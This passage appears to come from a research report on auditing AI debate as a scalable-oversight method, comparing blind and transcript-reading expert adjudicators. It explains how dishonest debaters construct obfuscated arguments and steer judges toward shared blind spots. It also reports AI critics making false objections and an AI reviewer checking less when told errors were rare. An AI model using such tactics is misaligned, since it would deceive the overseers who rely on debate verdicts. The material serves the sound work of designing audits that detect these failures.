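When the critic did help, it gave the judge something new to test. One programming problem required a tree (a branching structure of linked points) whose branch sizes added up to a given total. The judge first saw only the program, checked it against the examples in the problem statement, and accepted it. The critic then argued that the program allowed totals too small for any tree to have. The judge worked out a small case that neither debater had tried and found that the program failed.

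The critic's first statement provided nearly all of this benefit. For the three judges it helped, verdicts with and without the later rebuttals agreed 94% to 99% of the time. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the larger Qwen judge with a model as strong as the debaters, the gain from the critic's first statement fell from 18.5 to 4.6 points on a measure that weights right and wrong solutions equally. The stronger judge could already find many of the flaws from the answer alone.

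Critics made false objections to right answers in at most 2% of the puzzle debates but in 3% to 11% of the code debates. Elasky and colleagues think this is because a false account of what a program does sounds plausible to anyone who isn't running it. In one case, the critic stepped through a correct program, left out a line that updated a counter and said the output was wrong. When the other side pointed out the missing line, the critic repeated its mistake. An expert who runs the program can ignore such objections, which is a good reason to give adjudicators code they can run along with the transcript.

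### Lower average error, more missed failures

Reading improves an expert's average accuracy only if it corrects a larger share of answers, e × c, than it spoils, (1 − e) × m. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derives the same condition for AI models and points out that it quickly becomes harder to meet as the error rate, e, falls. At an error rate of 25%, the correction rate, c, must be more than three times the misleading rate, m. At 15%, it must be nearly six times m, and at 5%, 19 times m. An expert who is right 95% of the time therefore can't benefit if reading spoils more than about 5% of her right answers, even if it corrects every wrong one.

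Reitich gave two AI models 500 arithmetic problems, then had each solve them again after seeing the other's working. Llama 3.2 got 84% right at first. After seeing Mistral's working, it corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy fell to 67%. Mistral's accuracy rose from 35% to 85% after it saw Llama's working, as it corrected 263 answers and spoiled ten. People may be harder to mislead than these models, but reading a transcript will still make experts more accurate only if it corrects more of their answers than it spoils.

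Reitich also found that average rates can give bad predictions when the mix of problems changes, and that separate rates for each group of problems do better on average. For an audit, the groups that matter are debates with wrong verdicts and debates with right ones. In the running example of 1,000 debates, reading the transcript cuts the experts' overall error rate from 15% to 7.8%, but raises it from 15% to 60% on debates with wrong verdicts. The table shows the simplest way this could happen, in which reading never corrects an expert when the verdict is wrong and never misleads one when it is right.

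| | Failed debates (100) | Sound debates (900) | All debates (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong before reading | 15 | 135 | 150 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 0 | 117 | 117 |
| Right answers spoiled | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| Wrong after reading | 60 | 18 | 78 |

Across all debates, reading the transcript corrected 78% of wrong answers and made only 5% of right answers wrong. In the failed debates, it corrected none of the wrong answers and made 53% of the right answers wrong.

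Someone who wants the best answers to these 1,000 questions should let the experts read the debates, because 72 more answers will be right. But an auditor wants to know how often the judge was wrong. Rechecking the disagreements can remove the false alarms but can't find the failures that the experts missed.

Real failed debates may be less misleading than this, depending on what the losing side said. In the program that failed on zero, the critic had named the flaw and the judge had ignored it, so an expert who read the debate would probably have caught the failure. If the critic had missed the flaw too, the expert would have found only arguments for the wrong answer. This may be more common. In Elasky and colleagues' puzzle debates, the Gemini critic endorsed ten wrong answers and the Gemini judge accepted ten. For Claude, the totals were 24 and 22. The published totals don't show whether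 the critics and judges were wrong about the same answers, but the judges were about as accurate as their critics and seem to have mostly adopted the critics' assessments. Most of those failed debates therefore probably contained no objection to the wrong answer.

Debaters who must defend opposite answers will always raise some objection, but it may not be the one that matters. An auditor can check this by collecting failed debates on questions with known answers and counting how often the losing side identified the real flaw. If it usually did, experts who read the debates may catch failures that experts who haven't read them would miss. If it rarely did, reading will mostly give experts reasons to agree with the judge.

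## What does each protocol cost in expert time?

Exposed adjudication, in which the expert reads the debate first, often takes less expert time per answer than working blind. When the losing debater has named the real flaw, an expert who reads the transcript may confirm it in minutes, while one who works blind could spend a day looking for it. But the auditor may have to spend the hours she saves on finding out how far to trust the exposed answers.

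### When checking is cheaper than solving

A good example is the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1939. It concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of complex numbers into another. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant shows whether such a map is reversible near a given point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the whole map is reversible, so no two points can land in the same place.

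In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a three-variable counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which he credited to the AI model Claude Fable 5 (MathWorld, *Jacobian Conjecture*). It consists of three short formulas. Anyone who knows some calculus can check that the determinant is always −2 and that three particular points all map to (−1/4, 0, 0). The mathematician Terence Tao calls this "an extremely quick verification" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. He thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the formulas, because more than a thousand coefficients have to cancel at once. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) published a computer-checked verification on the day of the announcement, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

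A long proof can take an expert much more time to check. In 2004 the algebraist Mel Hochster spent about 100 hours checking every detail of Carolyn Dean's proof of the Jacobian conjecture in two variables. He declared it correct in an email that Agol passed on to a newsgroup (*lectures on Jacobian conjecture*, 2004). Dean later found a hole in the proof, according to an update to Woit's blog post *Proof of the Jacobian Conjecture* (2004). The two-variable case is still open.

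How much of a debate an expert has to check depends on the arguments in it. She can test a counterexample and ignore the rest of the transcript, but if one side offers forty steps that each depend on the last, she has to check all forty, and missing one error can lead her to the wrong answer.

Checking can also take longer than solving. The physicist with the rolling cans needs perhaps ten minutes to work out the energies. If the debaters have written thirty pages on viscous boundary layers, reading them will take her an hour, and following up the misleading parts will take longer still. Debaters who learn to write at length can make an exposed audit take longer without making the question any harder.

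Computers can take over some of the checking. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) measured ten mathematical results that OpenAI released with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program verify every step. A person needs to read only the statements, which make up 0.263% of the text, to check that the proofs establish the intended results. Reading them still takes an expert, and according to OpenAI's own records, no human expert had done it.

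Without a proof checker, an expert can sometimes replace one long check with a few small ones. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give the example of checking the product of two large tables of numbers, A and B, without redoing the multiplication. A reviewer picks a random list of zeros and ones, multiplies it by B and then by A, and checks whether multiplying the same list by the proposed answer gives the same result. A wrong answer passes each test at most half the time, so it passes five such tests at most about 3% of the time.

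That works because any mistake in the product is likely to show up in a random test. Zhang and colleagues' other example is a conference schedule, where one clash may affect only one of 200 requirements. A single random check would find that clash only 0.5% of the time, so the reviewer might as well check all 200. Most debates are probably more like the schedule than the multiplication, and some contain faults that no practical check can find.

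### How long experts take

The best figures on how long experts take to solve and review tasks come from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which tests AI models on real work from 44 occupations. Professionals reported that the tasks took an average of 404 minutes. Other professionals took an average of 109 minutes to review the models' work, or 27% as long.

The reviewers' job resembled an adjudicator's in that they compared two or more unlabelled pieces of work. But the 404 minutes include making slides and spreadsheets, which adjudicators don't do, so an audit may save less time. The 404 minutes are also the professionals' own estimates, whereas software timed the reviews. And the reviewers agreed with each other only 71% of the time. Much of that disagreement may be a matter of taste, but it is a reason not to treat a quick review as equal to a full solution.

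Mathematicians need longer. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) brought about 30 referees together for two days to grade 39 AI solutions to ten research problems. Each solution was at most 12 pages long and went to two or three referees, so each report took roughly five hours if they worked eight-hour days. The referees often complained that the solutions covered routine steps in great detail but glossed over the hardest ones, sometimes citing papers that didn't contain the claimed result. Most of the text therefore did little to help them decide whether the proof worked.

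*From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that in the next round, the organisers changed the scoring so that a wrong solution could score below zero, while a blank page scored zero. An AI system could now lose points for wasting a referee's time.

Studies of whether AI help saves people time on a whole task have had mixed results. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, cites one in which programmers finished 56% faster and another in which experienced developers took 19% longer. In a third, consultants using an AI model worked faster on a task the model handled badly, but were 19 percentage points less likely to get the answer right. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which recorded experts' times with and without AI, also notes that individual tasks can take longer with AI.

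The consultants' result should worry an auditor, because an expert can always save time by checking less. Lijo treats checking as a search. If finding a flaw takes κ minutes on average, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ)

If a flaw takes 30 minutes to find on average, an hour of checking finds it 86% of the time and 20 minutes finds it 49% of the time. Someone who believes errors are rare will sensibly stop sooner. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer of financial briefs, each with nine figures to check. When he told it that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. When he told it the true rate, it let none through.

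People may behave differently, but an expert who reads the debate first and has learned that the judge is usually right has the same reason to hurry. If a pilot study finds that these experts take only 20 minutes per answer, the auditor should find out what they checked in that time before using the figure in a budget.

### Questions that blind experts can't answer

Blind experts will sometimes give up, and if the auditor drops those questions, she loses some of the debates most likely to have failed. In the earlier mix, the judge errs on 5% of the 800 easy questions and 30% of the 200 hard ones, so the true failure rate is 10%. If blind experts abandon half of the hard questions, the remaining 900 debates contain 70 failures, and even a perfect adjudicator would measure a failure rate of only 7.8%.

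Patwardhan and colleagues' results suggest that AI systems do worse on the kind of question experts would abandon. Relative to human professionals, the models did best on tasks that took under two hours and steadily worse as tasks grew longer. The models worked alone, though, and nobody seems to have measured whether debates fail more often on questions that take experts longer.

The FDA, which regulates medical tests in the United States, also warns manufacturers that a study makes a test look better than it is if it leaves out patients who are hard to diagnose. When a test gives unclear results, the FDA suggests calculating its performance twice, counting all the unclear results first as positive and then as negative. An auditor can do the same with unanswered questions. In the example, the failure rate lies between 7%, if the verdicts in all 100 abandoned debates are right, and 17%, if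 they are all wrong.

Making experts guess doesn't help much. On a yes-or-no question, a pure guess disagrees with half of the right verdicts and half of the wrong ones, so it carries no information about the judge.

Reading the debate sometimes lets an expert settle a question she couldn't have settled alone. Before July 2026, an expert asked about the Jacobian conjecture in three variables without seeing the debate would have had no answer, and more time probably wouldn't have helped. With a transcript containing the counterexample, she could have settled the question in a morning. This is a stronger argument for reading the debate first than the hours it saves. But when the transcript contains nothing she can check, she needs to be able to reply that she couldn't settle the question, or the auditor will mistake a guess for an answer.

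### What a fixed budget buys

Suppose a blind answer takes four hours and an exposed answer takes one, close to the ratio in GDPval. In the running example, f is 10%, blind experts err 15% of the time, and the disagreement rate is 22% for a blind audit and 5.8% for an exposed one.

If the auditor already knows e, the standard error of the corrected blind estimate is

√(d(1 − d)/n) / (1 − 2e)

where n is the number of debates. With 400 hours she gets 100 blind answers. The square root comes to 4.1 percentage points, and dividing by 0.70 gives 5.9.

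In the same 400 hours, experts can give 400 exposed answers, which brings the standard error down to 1.2 points. But if the auditor reports the disagreement rate uncorrected, the estimate is also 4.2 points too low on average. The typical error is then √(4.2² + 1.2²) ≈ 4.4 points, which is still smaller than the unbiased audit's error on this small budget.

With ten times the budget, the blind audit's typical error falls to 1.9 points, while the exposed audit's falls only to 4.2 because more sampling does not remove bias. Above about 760 hours, the blind audit has the smaller typical error.

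So far this assumes that somebody has already measured e. If the auditor has to measure it herself, she should spend about 40% of her blind experts' hours on questions with known answers, and her typical error rises to 10 percentage points with 400 hours and 3.2 with 4,000. She could also correct the exposed audit by having experts read debates on questions with known answers to measure a_F and a_C. The table gives typical errors in percentage points when the hours are split between auditing and calibration to minimize error.

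| Audit | 400 hours | 4,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Blind, e already known | 5.9 | 1.9 |
| Blind, e measured within the budget | 10.0 | 3.2 |
| Exposed, uncorrected | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Exposed, a_F and a_C measured within the budget | about 6 | 1.8 |

The last row is surprisingly good. Exposed answers are so much cheaper that an auditor who starts from nothing does better by reading debates and correcting for the damage than by working blind. (The figure for 400 hours is rough, because it rests on fewer than 20 known failures.)

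However, that row depends on the known failures being as misleading as the real ones. If they are a little easier to see through, so that the auditor measures a_F as 50% when it is really 60%, she will report a failure rate of 7.9% no matter how many hours she spends. The blind audit's calibration can be wrong too, but the auditor can reuse it when the debaters change. From the second audit onwards, the fair comparison is between the first and last rows, which differ very little.

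### Checking exposed answers against a blind subsample

An auditor can also combine the protocols by collecting exposed answers to many questions and blind answers to a random subsample of them, which statisticians call two-phase sampling. In the example, exposed experts disagree with 5.8% of verdicts in both the large sample and the subsample, while blind experts disagree with 22% in the subsample. Adding the 16.2-point gap to the large sample's 5.8% gives an estimated blind disagreement rate of 22%. The auditor still has to correct this estimate with e, because blind experts make mistakes too. She doesn't need a_F or any known failures, because the subsample measures the transcript's effect on the debates she is auditing.

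Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) worked out when such a mixture is worthwhile in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*. They were writing about cheap AI graders and expensive human ones, but the same mathematics applies here. If a blind answer takes four times as much expert time as an exposed one, the exposed answers are worth collecting only if they differ from the blind ones on fewer than 0.8 × d(1 − d) of the debates, which is 13.7% here.

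In the running example, the mixture fails this test. Reading the transcript changed 162 of 1,000 answers (16.2%) in the simplest version of the example, so the auditor should spend the whole budget on blind answers. Giving the exposed answers less weight in the formula wouldn't make them worth collecting unless each took less than about 15 minutes.

Two-phase sampling can help only slightly even when reading the debate changes few answers. If reading changed 5% of answers, the best plan would be to get blind answers for about a third of the sample, and 400 hours of expert time would give a typical error of 5.7 points instead of 5.9. If reading also took only ten minutes, the error would fall to 4.2 points. Two-phase sampling is therefore best suited to short transcripts that seldom change an expert's answer.

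Angelopoulos and colleagues also show how to choose a better subsample. The auditor should pick each debate for a blind answer with a probability proportional to the square root of the chance that the two answers differ. If unsure exposed experts are four times as likely as confident ones to differ from a blind expert, she should sample their debates twice as often and give each one half the weight. She won't know these chances in advance, so she needs a pilot study to estimate them. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends the method to several cheap raters, so an auditor could add an AI grader.

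### Reviewing only the disagreements

Auditors could also save expert time by accepting every answer that matches the verdict and sending only the disagreements to a second panel. In the exposed audit of 1,000 debates, the second panel would do 58 reviews instead of 1,000. Medical researchers call this method discrepant analysis, or discrepant resolution, and the FDA tells manufacturers not to use its results to estimate a test's accuracy.

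The FDA illustrates the problem with an example of 220 patients. A new test and an older, imperfect one agree on 211 of them, or 95.9%. A perfect third test, run on the other nine, agrees with the new test on eight. If researchers replace the older test's results with the third test's for those nine, the new test appears to be right for 219 patients, or 99.5%. But both tests were wrong about seven of the patients on whom they agreed, so the new test was right for only 212, or 96.4%.

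The bias arises because the third test can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. Even settling the 220 disagreements in the blind audit by coin toss would lower the failure rate from 22% to about 11%, which happens to be close to the true rate. In the exposed audit, it would lower the rate from 5.8% to 2.9%. A flawless panel would do better than a coin toss, but it would still miss every failure that the first expert missed.

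*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of ways to evaluate tests without a perfect reference, also advises against the method. Some researchers now retest disagreements only to learn about them. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a third test agreed with the new system in 55 of 86 disagreements, but the researchers did not change their original results.

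The remedy, according to the FDA, is to apply a trustworthy third test to some of the agreements as well as the disagreements. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) describes such a check. An AI judge had compared AI-written proofs with human ones, and two experts reviewed all 29 proofs it had flagged as wrong, along with a random 18 of the 371 it had classed as valid but different from the human proof. They rejected three of the 29 flags. The sample of 18 is so small that even if the experts had found nothing wrong in it, as many as 15% of the 371 could still have been misclassified.

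In a debate audit, checking the agreements uses up most of the expert time that the audit saves. Suppose a flawless panel reviews all 58 disagreements from the exposed audit and a random 100 of the 942 agreements. Its estimate is unbiased, with a typical error of 2.4 points. The panel would do equally well by ignoring the exposed experts' answers and reviewing 158 debates chosen at random, which would save the 1,000 hours those experts spent reading. With those answers, the panel could reduce the error to 2.1 points by reviewing 142 agreements and only 16 disagreements, because most of the failures are among the agreements.

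## Can either protocol detect failures caused by obfuscated arguments?

When an obfuscated argument wins a debate, neither debater can find its false step. A blind expert can still detect the failure if she can answer the question in some other way. An expert who reads the debate and judges the argument step by step will usually miss the failure. If the expert can't answer the question herself, neither protocol can determine whether the debate reached the wrong answer.

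### Debates about physics

The best-known examples of obfuscated arguments come from debates between people. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a project that tested debate on physics problems about things such as icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Members of the research team did much of the debating, and paid contractors also took part.

The first judges, who were online workers, judged poorly, partly because they weren't paying attention or didn't reason well, so the researchers began to screen the workers. A judge had to get all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics problem wrong, which ensured that the debate questions were still hard for them. Another person, who saw neither the debate nor the answer, settled disputes about what a question meant.

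In each round, the debaters broke their cases into smaller claims and objected to each other's. The debate then moved to one disputed claim, which they broke down further, until the dispute was small enough for the judge to settle. Whoever won the last round won the debate. The format works if the honest debater can steer the debate toward the mistake. But dishonest debaters could often build arguments in which the honest debater knew there was a mistake but not where it was.

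Barnes and Christiano describe how to construct an obfuscated argument. The dishonest debater picks a claim related to the answer that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The claim must also be substantial enough to support the answer and sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater argues that the claim is true and that it implies the answer, then defends both points in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has so many false claims to build on that the wrong answer follows easily.

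Honest arguments looked much the same. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out some of them, and these already had 20 to 30 claims with most of the argument still missing. A mistake in any one of many of these claims could have made the whole argument fail. In one argument, the largest gap between the two sides' probabilities for any final claim was about 100% against 96%. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure to favor the honest side, which the researchers thought was probably too much to expect.

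Honest arguments get this long because experts don't usually reach their answers in steps a layperson could check. A physicist may be 90% sure of an answer because she has solved many similar problems. To convince the judge, she has to justify each shortcut or do without it.

Barnes and Christiano didn't report how often the tactic won. The team tested its ideas mostly on its own members, according to *Writeup*, an account of an earlier stage of the project. So an auditor can't use these debates to estimate how common such failures are. The tactic may matter less in free-form debates, where a dishonest debater can be vague or change the subject instead.

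### One false claim in four

Barnes and Christiano also constructed an obfuscated argument in formal logic, where it is possible to prove that the mistake is equally likely to be anywhere. Let F be a false statement that the debater has to defend. The debater picks another statement, A, which has a 50% chance of being true, and makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Together these imply F, so one of them must be false. If A is false, it is claim 1. If A is true, it is claim 2. (In logic, "if A, then F" counts as true whenever A is false.) The debater then picks two more statements, B and C, which also have a 50% chance of being true, and uses them to split each claim in two:

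- 1.1: If B is true, then A is true.
- 1.2: If claim 1.1 is true, then A is true.
- 2.1: If C is true, then claim 2 is true.
- 2.2: If claim 2.1 is true, then claim 2 is true.

Exactly one of these four claims is false, and which one depends on A, B and C.

| A | B or C | False claim | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | B true | 1.1 | 25% |
| False | B false | 1.2 | 25% |
| True | C true | 2.1 | 25% |
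| True | C false | 2.2 | 25% |

For example, if A is false and B is true, claim 1.1 has a true condition and a false conclusion, so it is false. Claim 1.2 has a false condition, so it counts as true. Both parts of claim 2 are true because claim 2 is true. Anyone who can't tell whether A, B and C are true has no reason to suspect one of the four claims more than another.

If the debater keeps splitting each claim in two, there are 1,024 claims after ten rounds, and still only one is false. An expert who checks 50 of them at random will find it 4.9% of the time. She would have to check 512 for an even chance of finding it and 973 for a 95% chance.

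Finding nothing wrong in 50 claims should barely reassure her. If she initially thought the argument was equally likely to be honest or obfuscated, her probability that it is obfuscated should fall only from 50% to 48.7%. In practice, 50 successful checks would probably make her much more confident than that.

Random checks work far better on arguments whose conclusions hold despite a few false claims. If a conclusion can be wrong only when at least a tenth of the claims are false, 50 random checks of an argument for a wrong conclusion will find a false claim more than 99% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people may be able to trust only arguments that can tolerate some false claims or are short enough to search for errors.

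### What each expert can detect

A person can know that an argument is wrong without finding the mistake. Barnes and Christiano imagine a debate about whether RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits, has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a standard test which shows that it does, and proves that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that no range contains a prime factor. The test takes a computer very little time, but nobody knows an efficient way to find the factors.

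Suppose the judge sides with the dishonest debater. A blind mathematician runs the test, answers that there are factors, and so exposes the wrong verdict. A mathematician who instead spends her time searching the ranges will almost certainly find nothing. (Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would work in a real debate, because the two arguments look so different. The arguments about physics were harder to tell apart.)

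The table shows what can happen when an obfuscated argument has won and the verdict is wrong.

| Situation | Blind expert | Exposed expert |
|---|---|---|
| She can answer the question alone | Usually gets it right and reveals the failure, without finding the faulty step | May find every step she inspects sound and agree with the verdict |
| She can't answer alone, but the losing debater gave a short, sound argument | Guesses or gives up | Can check that argument and reveal the failure |
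| She can't answer alone, but the winning argument looks suspicious to her | Guesses or gives up | Has a reason to doubt the verdict, but no answer of her own |
| She can't answer alone, and nothing looks suspicious | Guesses or gives up | Finds every step she inspects sound and probably agrees with the verdict |

In the first row, an exposed expert could also solve the problem herself and notice that her answer contradicts the transcript. She would then be relying on the same knowledge as the blind expert, but would have to trust it over an argument she can find no flaw in.

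The last row is the most worrying for an auditor because an exposed expert who agrees with the verdict makes the debate look sound, whereas a blind expert who gives up leaves a visible gap in the data. Debate is meant for questions that people can't answer alone, so many of the most important failures could fall in this row.

Obfuscation could also make an exposed audit miss a decline in the system's accuracy. In the running example, 100 of 1,000 verdicts are wrong, and exposed experts catch 40 of these failures and raise 18 false alarms. Suppose further training teaches the debaters to obfuscate, so that they win 50 more debates with false answers. If exposed experts catch only 4.9% of these new failures, their disagreement rate will rise from 5.8% to 5.9%, while the true failure rate rises from 10% to 15%. If blind experts can answer these 50 questions as accurately as the rest, their disagreement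 rate will rise from 22% to 25.5%, and the usual correction will give exactly 15%.

### Arguments that look wrong to an expert

Barnes and Christiano's post didn't settle whether an independent expert could find the flaw in an obfuscated argument. When a reader asked in the comments whether they had tested this by showing the transcripts to other experts, Barnes answered "Not systematically" and said she would be excited to see such experiments. She warned that people may not be naturally good at building these arguments, so AI models might do it better.

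In 2025 Geoffrey Irving, who helped to invent AI safety via debate, wrote that later experiments had been too underpowered to detect the problem of obfuscated arguments. He was commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary of a newer protocol by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025). Barnes replied that she would like to see well-trained judges engage deeply with each debate, and that researchers should test whether those judges reach the right answer very reliably. Many studies test only whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. That requires so many debates that each one has to be cheap and shallow.

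Barnes also pointed out in 2020 that an obfuscated argument only has to look normal to the judge. An expert may find it suspicious without being able to explain why. For example, she might have solved many physics problems and feel that this approach is needlessly messy. A debater can't persuade a lay judge with that feeling, but an adjudicator doesn't have to persuade anyone. This favors exposure, because a blind expert can't become suspicious of an argument she never sees.

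But an expert's suspicion isn't enough to count a verdict as wrong, since honest arguments can be messy too. Suppose 5% of the long arguments that win are obfuscated, and an expert is suspicious of 60% of those and 20% of the honest ones. Then only about 14% of the arguments she suspects will be obfuscated. The auditor would do better to treat her suspicion as a reason to spend more time on a debate.

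Someone who has the transcript can also test whether anybody would have found a mistake of the relevant kind. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) proposes letting one debater challenge the other with similar problems that the challenger built from solutions it already knew. In the RSA-2048 debate, the challenger could multiply two large primes and ask which range contains the smaller one. If the other debater can't tell, there is no reason to trust its claim that none of the ranges for RSA-2048 contains a factor.

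An auditor could adapt this by planting mistakes in copies of a long argument. If the debaters find 95% of the planted mistakes but none in the original, the chance that the original contains a hidden mistake falls from 50% to about 5%. The auditor learns far more from this than from 50 random checks. However, the planted mistakes must be as hard to find as a real one, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* warns that its own version of the method fails on some kinds of problem.

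### Rules that make obfuscation unprofitable

Another approach is to change the rules of debate so that obfuscated arguments stop winning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate, in which one AI system, the prover, answers the question and breaks its answer into smaller claims. Another, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it thinks is wrong and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues with that claim, and in the last round a person judges a claim directly.

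The prover gains when it correctly predicts the direction of the estimator's error, and gains more when the error is larger. Nobody knows the truth before the last round, so the protocol checks whether the estimator's probability for a claim is consistent with its probabilities for the claim's parts.

Under these rules, the estimator doesn't have to find the mistake. Suppose the prover splits a false answer into ten claims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover does the same in the next round, the estimator is off by at most one point. The prover therefore gains almost nothing by obfuscating.

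Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest prover with a suitable argument can earn a minimum average reward whatever the estimator does. They also proved that a prover that often lies will earn less on average against a good estimator, which needs only moderately more computation than the prover. (The original 2025 proof contained an error in how it defined stability. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and fixed it, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.)

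The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The argument must be stable, meaning that small errors about the parts can't have a large effect on the whole.
- The prover must know the right answer to every smaller claim that could come up.
- The estimator must be able to draw on the same knowledge as the prover. Irving expects this to hold when both are copies of one model, but not when the prover is much stronger.
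- Training must lead the prover to its best strategy against an estimator that responds well.
- The person's judgments in the last round must be right.

An argument is stable if, when each part has at most a probability x of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρx of changing. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. At least a quarter of those favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that the majority is overturned is at most 4%, even if the errors are linked, so ρ is 4.

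A proof with 1,024 essential steps is much less stable. If each step has a 0.1% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the proof has about a 64% chance of containing a mistake. Barnes objected in the comments that the protocol rules out arguments in which errors accumulate like this. The corrected version has much the same limitation. With ten rounds in which every claim splits into two essential parts, ρ is 2, and training needs on the order of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, debates to get a useful signal, which is no better than checking claims at random.

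For the same reason, Barnes doubted that prover-estimator debate solves her original examples. She wanted to distinguish long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, but the protocol rejects both unless the honest prover can find a more stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because rejecting both errs on the side of safety. Barnes thinks honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence, which would have made their arguments more stable.

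### What an audit would still have to check

An audit of prover-estimator debates should count rejected right answers separately from accepted wrong ones. Both errors can show up as disagreements with an expert, but a system that accepts 10% of wrong answers may be dangerous, whereas rejecting right answers at that rate only makes a system less useful.

The auditor also can't assume that training worked. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models to play both roles in debates about long reading passages. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and the prover hardly changed during training. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way such models learn. But the models had only one to eight billion parameters, and in the sample debate they published, the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the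 answer it was defending. A prover must be able to break down an argument coherently before it can obfuscate one, and Guan and Hou acknowledge that they didn't test obfuscation.

If training does work, the prover's average reward provides a check that doesn't require experts to answer the original questions. Against a well-trained estimator, the share of questions that the prover answers correctly is at least

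(R − η) × ρ^(d+1)

where R is the average reward, η is a small allowance for the estimator's limited computation, and d is the number of levels into which the argument splits. If ρ is 2, d is 3, R is 0.06 and η is 0.001, at least 94% of the answers are right. The guarantee covers the average and can't identify which answers are wrong. It would also fail if the people who judge the last round made systematic mistakes, so the auditor needs some independent evidence about their judgments.

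### Blind spots that the expert shares with the judge

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments as separate requirements. A debate can break a question down perfectly and still produce a wrong answer if people misjudge the small claims at the end.

Irving (2025) analysed this problem for UK AISI in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. He assumed that people answer at most a small share, ε, of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones. He suggested letting the objecting debater overwrite a person's answers on up to that share of questions. The other debater can then win only with an argument that doesn't depend on any small group of answers. Irving showed that this works for debaters with unlimited computing power, but it is unclear whether it works for realistic ones.

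The commenter Wei Dai argued that under this rule the objector could overwrite every answer that matters to a question, because those answers may be a tiny share of all possible answers. For example, if ε is 0.1% and fewer than one question in 1,000 concerns a certain rare disease, the objector could defeat any argument about that disease.

Irving identified another problem, which matters more for audits. The size of ε depends on which questions people answer. They might err on 1% of the questions they normally meet, but debaters trained to win could steer most debates toward questions like those in that 1%. For example, if people tend to think gloomy claims are improbable, a debater can make its case depend on how they judge a gloomy claim. Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, also argues that debaters can exploit the judge's blind spots this way.

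Experiments with AI judges suggest this is a real risk. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* found that selecting debaters' arguments by how well they persuade a fixed judge can favor arguments that exploit the judge's errors. More rounds of debate reduced the problem where it occurred.

One argument for blind adjudication is that debaters usually don't choose the question they debate, so a blind expert's mistakes should occur at her normal rate. An exposed expert follows the debate to the small claim that decided it, and the debaters may have steered it there because people misjudge such claims. If she shares the judge's blind spot, she will make the same mistake. A blind expert can share it too, but she will make that mistake only if the original question happens to depend on the same kind of claim.

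An auditor can measure this kind of error more directly by sampling the small claims on which debates ended. Irving notes that we can learn which questions people have to answer from how the trained debaters behave. Experts could judge these claims without seeing the rest of the debate, and should be able to do so quickly because the claims are short. If judges get 1% of ordinary claims wrong but 15% of the final ones, the debaters are probably steering toward claims that judges tend to get wrong.

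However, this test would miss almost all obfuscated arguments. When an obfuscated argument wins, the last claim is nearly always true and the judge is right to accept it, even though the answer to the original question is wrong. The auditor therefore also needs experts to answer some of the original questions.

Wei Dai also asked how anyone could measure ε on questions whose answers nobody knows. Irving replied that in some cases larger teams with more expertise and more time can give more accurate answers. But checking against their answers only reveals mistakes that time and expertise can correct. UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists limited attention, flawed reasoning, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the causes of systematic error. An expert with four hours is less likely than the judge to overlook something, but she may well have the same moral blind spots.

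Irving gives an example from AI safety research. Many organisations plan to have AI systems do this research under human oversight, and "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work". If a debate ends with a verdict that a new scheme is safe, the obvious adjudicators are safety researchers. They may share the judge's optimism, and keeping the transcript from them won't remove it.

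Adding more adjudicators with the same bias can make matters worse. Voudouris proposes juries of human judges, but warns that they help only when the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated.

An auditor could recruit adjudicators who are likely to have different biases, such as some researchers who doubt a safety scheme and others who favor it. Suppose both groups work blind on random samples of the same debates, and the doubters reject 20% of the verdicts that a scheme is safe while the supporters reject 5%. The auditor would learn from the gap that the measured failure rate depends heavily on whom she asks, but not which group is right.

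## Can an expert answer first and read the debate afterwards?

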